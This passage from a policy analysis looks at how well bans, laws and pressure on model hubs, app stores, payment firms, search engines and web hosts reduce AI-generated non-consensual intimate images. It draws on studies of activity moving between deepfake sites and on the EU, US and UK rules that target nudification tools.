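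The closure may even have reduced the total number of posts. Suppose MrDeepFakes was still receiving 134 posts a week when it shut. Its closure then led to a net fall across the three sites if fewer than 134 of the 840 extra posts on Websites A and B, or about 16%, replaced posts from the closed site. It isn't possible to tell from the study whether that was the case. The site may also have been much busier in its final months than it was on average.

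The study provides good evidence that a new law and the loss of a leading site did not together reduce deepfake activity quickly. It provides less evidence about the effect of a law that is being enforced. Platforms had a year to set up the removal procedures the Act requires, so those duties did not yet apply, and the researchers saw no sign of takedowns on the forums.

Posts are also an imperfect measure of harm. The researchers counted what people shared or requested, not what they made and kept, and they had no figures for views. A video on MrDeepFakes, the best-known deepfake site, may have had a far larger audience than a picture on a board that deletes its threads within days. MrDeepFakes officially allowed deepfakes only of well-established celebrities, although Han and colleagues found little enforcement of that rule. If the growth on the request board mostly involved private people,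 the kinds of people targeted also changed when activity moved between sites.

### Civitai's new rules and the copied models

Civitai introduced stricter content rules on 23 April 2025 and banned models of real people the following month. Wang and colleagues found that copies of many models appeared on the archive site almost immediately. The largest monthly spike in their collection was in April 2025. The archive held 62% of that month's entries, and 79% of those arrived from Civitai on 24 April, the day after the stricter rules were introduced.

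The study doesn't give the number of files copied that day, but its other figures imply at least 580. Wang and colleagues call this a rapid migration and suggest that the new policy influenced where developers chose to publish, but the data don't establish either claim. The archive only mirrors other hubs, and a few people with an automatic program could have copied several hundred files in a day, possibly without the developers' knowledge. The copying also doesn't show how many of the developers' users began visiting the archive.

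The study found almost as many prohibited models added to Civitai itself in May (446) as in April (451). The researchers found these models by searching the site, so both counts omit any that Civitai had already removed. The May figure also comes too early to show the full effect of the ban on depicting real people.

Download counts do not show whether users moved. Models on the archive averaged about 23,000 downloads each, compared with about 1,500 on Civitai, but people have more reason to preserve popular models than obscure ones, and the study does not separate downloads made through the archive from those a model had already received elsewhere. To show that users moved, researchers would need the number of people who downloaded prohibited models from each site before and after April 2025, which probably only the sites' owners have.

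More than 5,000 banned models of real people reappeared on Hugging Face, equal to about one-seventh of the 35,000 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The two counts used different methods, and copies may also have appeared on other sites. Still, the comparison suggests that the ban made many of the models harder to find, especially for people who would have searched Civitai and looked no further.

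People who had already downloaded an adapter could also share it privately. Medeiros and colleagues describe forum members passing on models, adapters and tutorials through temporary file-sharing services and messaging apps such as Telegram. Their data begin in June 2025, after the ban, so they can't show how much of this sharing was new.

These private channels are less convenient than a public hub because a newcomer has to find the community, ask for a file and hope the link still works. Medeiros and colleagues found 156 celebrity adapters on the technical forum over 165 days, far fewer than the 35,000 on public hubs, though one forum can't represent all private sharing. They see Civitai's policy as evidence that hosting services can act effectively and that outsiders can measure the result.

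Civitai's new rules seem to have done little to eliminate the banned models, but they may have reduced the number of people who came across them. The ban would have mattered most to casual visitors, while skilled users had time to save what they wanted. Archived copies appeared the day after the new rules, which suggests that a hub planning to ban a type of model could remove the files before it announces the policy. However, this would give developers of harmless models less chance to object.

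### Restrictions in other fields

A replacement site, MrDeepFakes, opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake community. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe mixed results from other bans of online communities. Some reduced activity and abusive language on the original platform, while after others the members regrouped somewhere less visible.

One parallel is a pair of American laws against sex trafficking, FOSTA and SESTA. Two weeks after Congress passed them in 2018, two large websites for sex advertising stopped operating. A study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, advertisements and visits had risen significantly on foreign sites outside the reach of American law.

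That study had an advantage over the research on deepfakes because it measured violence as well as website activity. A similar study of MrDeepFakes would test whether fewer women were harassed or lost work after the site closed. The parallel is imperfect because buyers and sellers of sex need to find each other, which gives both a strong reason to gather on whichever site replaces the old one. Someone with a nudify app can make a fake alone and may not need a replacement site.

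Services that sell denial-of-service attacks resemble nudify apps more closely. Their customers pay to have a website flooded with traffic until it stops working, and need no technical skill. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research that found similar resilience after police action against these services, and after the closure of dark-web markets and an extremist forum.

These attacks are also much easier to count than fake nudes. Network operators can record an attack whether or not the victim complains, so researchers can check whether attacks fell after a takedown, even if the services soon return under new names. A fake nude on someone's phone leaves no such record, so researchers may learn that a nudify app has reopened under another name but not whether its customers came back.

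Research on online piracy offers evidence about a milder restriction, which leaves material online but makes it slightly harder to find. Search engines do this when they rank pirate sites lower, and model hubs do it when they hide a model from their search pages. The research supports the idea that small obstacles deter casual users, but people who can't easily find a pirated film can usually rent a legal copy, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful substitute. He may give up more readily than a film fan, because the only alternatives are illegal or humiliating to be caught using, or he may persist because nothing else would satisfy him.

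Criminologists have studied displacement for much longer, mostly in physical places. When a city installs better lighting on one street, they can compare burglaries there with burglaries on the surrounding streets. Crime may move to those streets, but they can also become safer if burglars don't know exactly where the improvement ends. Use of nudify apps could similarly have fallen in January 2026 if publicity about Grok made people afraid to use them.

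Low displacement in studies of street crime would be weak grounds for expecting the same online. A burglar who changes streets has to learn a new area and risk being seen there, while someone refused by Grok on X could open Grok's own website in another tab. The method of those studies is easier to apply online than their findings. Researchers could start counting use of neighbouring apps, hubs and forums before the next restriction takes effect, to give them a baseline.

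## Legal duties and pressure on hubs, app stores and payment firms

Someone whose request is blocked by one generator has to find another, and often needs a website that runs it and a way to pay. Governments and companies can intervene at each of these steps, even when the model is free to download.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses more than a hundred sources to sort the technologies behind AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) into 11 kinds. It then identifies which kinds are targeted by the main federal law and each of 63 state laws.

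| Role | Technology | US laws that target it |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets | None |
| Creation | Generative models | Arkansas, Tennessee, Texas |
| Creation | Apps and websites that run the models | Arkansas, Minnesota, Tennessee, Texas |
| Distribution | Social networks and other sites where images spread | Federal law, California, New York |
| Discovery | Communities that teach people to make fakes | None |
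| Discovery | Search engines | None |
| Discovery | Advertising platforms | None |
| Discovery | App stores | None |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms, including model hubs | None |
| Infrastructure | Web hosts, sign-in services and similar providers | None |
| Money | Payment processors | None |

Only five of the 63 state laws explicitly target technology companies or tools. Minnesota passed a sixth such law on 7 May 2026. Most of the others punish individuals who make, request or share the images.

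Companies in the "None" rows may still have duties under more general laws. Model hubs are in one of those rows, even though Kamachee and colleagues consider them a bottleneck in the supply of abuse tools.

### The EU ban on nudification and CSAM systems

The EU has gone further than the US federal government by banning some of the tools themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two prohibitions to the AI Act, and both began to apply on 2 December 2026.

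Point (ba) prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of systems that create or alter realistic pictures, video or sound to show an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person taking part in sexual acts. The ban applies unless the person has consented, and the consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Point (bb) sets a similar ban for CSAM, with an exception for people who have a legal right to make it, such as police investigators.

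A company that offers a system breaks the ban in either of two cases:

- Making the forbidden material is "the intended purpose of the AI system".
- The material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

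The ban therefore covers general-purpose generators that lack reasonable safeguards, as well as nudify apps. Grok's image editor followed plain requests in December 2025, so a similar tool launched today would probably break the ban if it produced nudes of real people.

However, many of Grok's pictures would still have been legal under these rules. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, exclude partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts from the ban. An edit that puts a colleague in a bikini or removes a woman's hijab is usually still allowed under the ban, however much it distresses the person shown.

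The ban allows tools for consensual sexual images. According to the recitals, a company that offers one should collect the depicted person's consent and be able to show it. An adult performer could then use a specialised service that checks consent, even if mainstream services refuse all such requests.

### Open-weight releases under the EU ban

Alexandersson (2026) points out in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to prohibited practices. He treats someone who fine-tunes a model or makes a LoRA adapter to digitally undress people as a provider. But the ban applies to AI systems, and he considers it less clear whether it covers distributing the weights alone.

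The ban's reach also depends on what counts as "significant technical modification", which the regulation doesn't define. AI Forensics used unmodified image-editing models to undress a woman in an image. Fine-tuning a model to produce new sexual content looks more significant. An adapter falls between these, because making one takes some skill but loading someone else's takes very little. Most of the models that people share for prohibited uses are adapters, so whether adapters count as significant modification will decide how much of the open-model chain the ban affects.

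The regulation also sets the standard for safeguards at what is reasonable for the particular system. The recitals list data cleaning, refusal training and output filters among the options. Under the recitals, what a developer must do about reported misuse depends partly on whether the system was released as open source.

The ban may affect open models more before release than after. Few developers of open video models say they filter sexual content out of their training data, and a developer that skips this filtering now risks a fine if authorities decide that the ban covers its release. But the ban can't recall copies that people already have.

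### Who enforces it, and against whom

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. People can complain to them or go directly to court. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The ban probably does not extend to private individuals who create these images, although Alexandersson writes that it does. The ban on use applies to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate may therefore be liable under national criminal law instead.

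The ban applies to operators outside the EU if they offer their tools there, but an authority has to identify them before it can collect a fine. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the deadline, that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. That is far too soon to judge enforcement, but the operators had known about the deadline for months and most had evidently not blocked European visitors.

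Criminal law on CSAM may soon extend to the tools used to make it. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from an association of hotlines that help get abuse material removed, describes a provisional agreement from June 2026 on a revised EU directive. The agreement addresses AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce CSAM, so it could cover people who modify open models for that purpose. It still needs formal adoption, and member states would then have to write it into national law.

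### American removal duties and tool laws

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or computer-generated. It also requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, which took effect in May 2026.

A removal duty applies however the picture was made, so using a private model instead of a hosted service doesn't help an offender avoid removal. The platform can also learn from a report that the person shown did not consent, which a content filter cannot detect. But the duty applies only after someone posts the picture and the victim finds it.

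The EU has the opposite gap. Its rules set no fixed deadline for removing these images, whereas the US and UK both require removal within 48 hours (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026, *Targeted and Ignored*). An EU resident may therefore have better legal protection against the app that made a fake than against a website that is slow to remove it.

State laws differ in which tools they cover. Arkansas Act 827 (HB1529, passed in 2025) lets the attorney general sue the provider or developer of an image generator that someone used to make deepfakes, if it lacked "reasonable safeguards". Tennessee's 2025 law covers tools designed to create the forbidden material. Ding and colleagues give the example of a nudifying tool that nobody has used yet, which Tennessee could act against but Arkansas might not. Tennessee's law might not cover a badly protected general-purpose generator that nobody designed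 for abuse, but Arkansas could sue if someone used it to make deepfakes.

The Arkansas approach also requires evidence of which technology made the picture. Nudify apps rarely disclose which model they use, so the attorney general may find it much easier to sue an app's operator than the developer of the open model behind the app.

Tennessee's law also applies to people who knowingly possess such a tool. It is one of the few rules that could cover a file already on someone's computer, but police would first need a reason to search the computer.

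Minnesota's law prohibits owners of websites, apps and other services from letting people use them to nudify pictures. Ding and colleagues read it as covering apps but not models. Texas makes it an offence to create intimate deepfakes without consent, but exempts makers of publicly accessible AI software under certain conditions.

The table shows how three of these measures apply along the open-model chain, on a plain reading. Courts have not yet settled the doubtful cases.

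| Person or company | EU ban | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Arkansas safeguards rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of an open model without safeguards | Yes for a complete system; unclear for weights alone | No | Possibly, once someone makes a deepfake with it |
| Maker of an adapter for undressing people | Probably | No | Possibly, on the same condition |
| Model hub | Unclear | Only for reported images posted there | Unclear |
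| Nudify app | Yes | No | Yes, once someone makes a deepfake with it |
| Person who makes a fake at home and keeps it | Probably not | No | No |
| Person who posts the fake | Probably not | Yes | No |

### UK offences and lawful testing

The UK has created offences of making or supplying nudification tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, introduces guidance for police on these offences ("purported" means the images are fake). Prosecutors should not need to trace a particular fake back to a tool to charge someone with supplying it. The supply offence is likely to work best against people in Britain who run an app or sell access to one, and much less well against anonymous operators abroad.

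Laws against CSAM also make it harder to test whether models are safe. A developer who asks a model for abuse images to find out whether it will produce them may be committing a crime.

In November 2025 the British government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to run such tests. The EU ban permits testing where national law provides a defence, so whether a test is lawful might vary between member states.

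Tests for adult NCII are easier to do lawfully, because testers can use a picture of an invented woman, as AI Forensics did.

### Payment firms and app stores

Companies can also cut off nudify apps without waiting for a new law. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment firms, asking them to look for sellers of deepfake NCII on their networks and refuse them service. Indicator estimates that nudify apps earn more than $36 million, some of which they could lose if payment firms refused them.

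Civitai, an important site, changed its rules after pressure from payment firms. These firms can also put pressure on people who sell custom adapters or subscriptions, but some sellers accept cryptocurrency, and people who share models for free have no payments to block. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a service that gives users their first few pictures free and asks only for an email address. A teenager who wants one picture of a classmate may therefore never have to pay.

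In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women or put them in minimal clothing. Ding and colleagues report that these apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, and that both companies removed dozens of them after press coverage.

Download counts probably overstate the abuse, because people may mostly use an app that can undress someone in a photo for other things. Revenue averaged about 17 cents per download, so most people evidently paid little or nothing. Still, the removals took the tools out of a place where teenagers look for apps. The removals did not affect websites that offer the same service in a phone's browser, or copies of models on home computers.

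An app store can also pressure a much larger company. NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes. Grok's owner had far more to lose from removal than the developer of a small nudify app, who can release it again under another name.

On the day the EU ban began, the Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to prevent the spread of nudify apps. It made these requests under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks. The requests may achieve more than fines against the apps, because the platforms' owners are easier to identify than the apps' owners.

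### Search results and web hosts

Search engines make nudify apps easy to find. In one audit cited by Ding and colleagues, three terms, including "undress app", were searched on Google, Yahoo and Bing, and every search returned at least one nudify app in the first 20 results. The 47 attorneys general asked search companies to add warnings and steer users away from this material. If fewer of these searches led to nudify apps, refusals by hosted services would prevent more fakes.

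A website stays online when search engines demote it, and its pages can still appear in search results after it closes. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that the sites depicted 50 of them, including 46 women, in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages on domains that authorities had seized or that had otherwise disappeared.

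Only eight of the 50 politicians had manipulated images online at the time. Another 22 had "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudify app next to a politician's biography or portrait. Removing these pages from search results could be unusually effective, since they are designed to attract people who search for a politician's name. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop a domain automatically once authorities seize it.

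Web hosts have more direct power over the apps. Indicator examined 85 nudify websites and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery and 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. These three companies could therefore disrupt most of the sites within days.

The sites could then move to less cooperative hosts. That might make them slower or less reliable, but nobody has measured how many users would stop using them as a result. Losing a supplier can end a large site, as happened to MrDeepFakes after a service provider withdrew, although activity on other forums continued.

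### Suits against nudify apps

Plaintiffs can sue an app's owner directly. San Francisco's city attorney announced in June 2025 that legal action had shut down ten websites that made these images. Meta has sued the company behind a network of nudify apps that advertised on its platforms, and victims have also filed suits.

The ten closed websites are few compared with the nearly 200 nudifying programs that Ding and Suresh counted. Closing them could have a larger effect than that number suggests if they had many visitors, or a smaller one if those visitors switched to one of the others. To measure the effect, researchers would need traffic figures for the closed sites and their competitors before and after the closures.

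Lawsuits work best when an app's owner can be identified and located and has some money. They can make running an app less attractive and can expose its suppliers to the court, but they don't remove the open model, which a competitor can use to build another app.

### Speech, process and small developers

People who defend lawful speech worry about the 48-hour deadline because a platform may not be able to check a claim in that time, and the easiest response is to remove whatever someone reports. An adult performer could lose lawful pictures to a false complaint, and a news site could lose a photograph that a politician dislikes. The law covers only intimate images, which reduces this risk but does not protect the performer, whose lawful pictures are also intimate.

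The EU ban restricts tools, so it poses a different risk to speech. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, supported a ban but warned that it must not catch legitimate uses. The final text partly addresses that concern. It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and the recitals protect medical tools, virtual clothes fitting and artistic nudes that don't depict a real person. A cautious company may still block more than the law requires, since it risks a large fine only for allowing too much.

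EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, objects that lawmakers rushed the prohibitions and ignored the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices. The regulation understandably cites an urgent need to act after the events on X. But EDRi's complaint has some merit, because companies had to comply from 2 December while the Commission's guidelines were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

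The European Parliament passed the measure containing the ban by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. The same vote postponed some of the Act's other duties, so the count is weak evidence of support for the ban itself.

Small developers have a more practical complaint about resources. OpenAI can pay for several layers of filters and people to run them, while a university group that trains an open model may struggle just to filter its data. The EU's "reasonable and adequate" standard allows for lighter requirements on such a group, but the group can't know in advance how much is enough.

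Rules written for large companies can also miss the worst tools. Ding and Suresh point out that blocking words in prompts is useless against a nudify app whose users only upload a photograph. A ban on tools intended for abuse avoids this problem and places no burden on ordinary small developers, because it doesn't require better filters.
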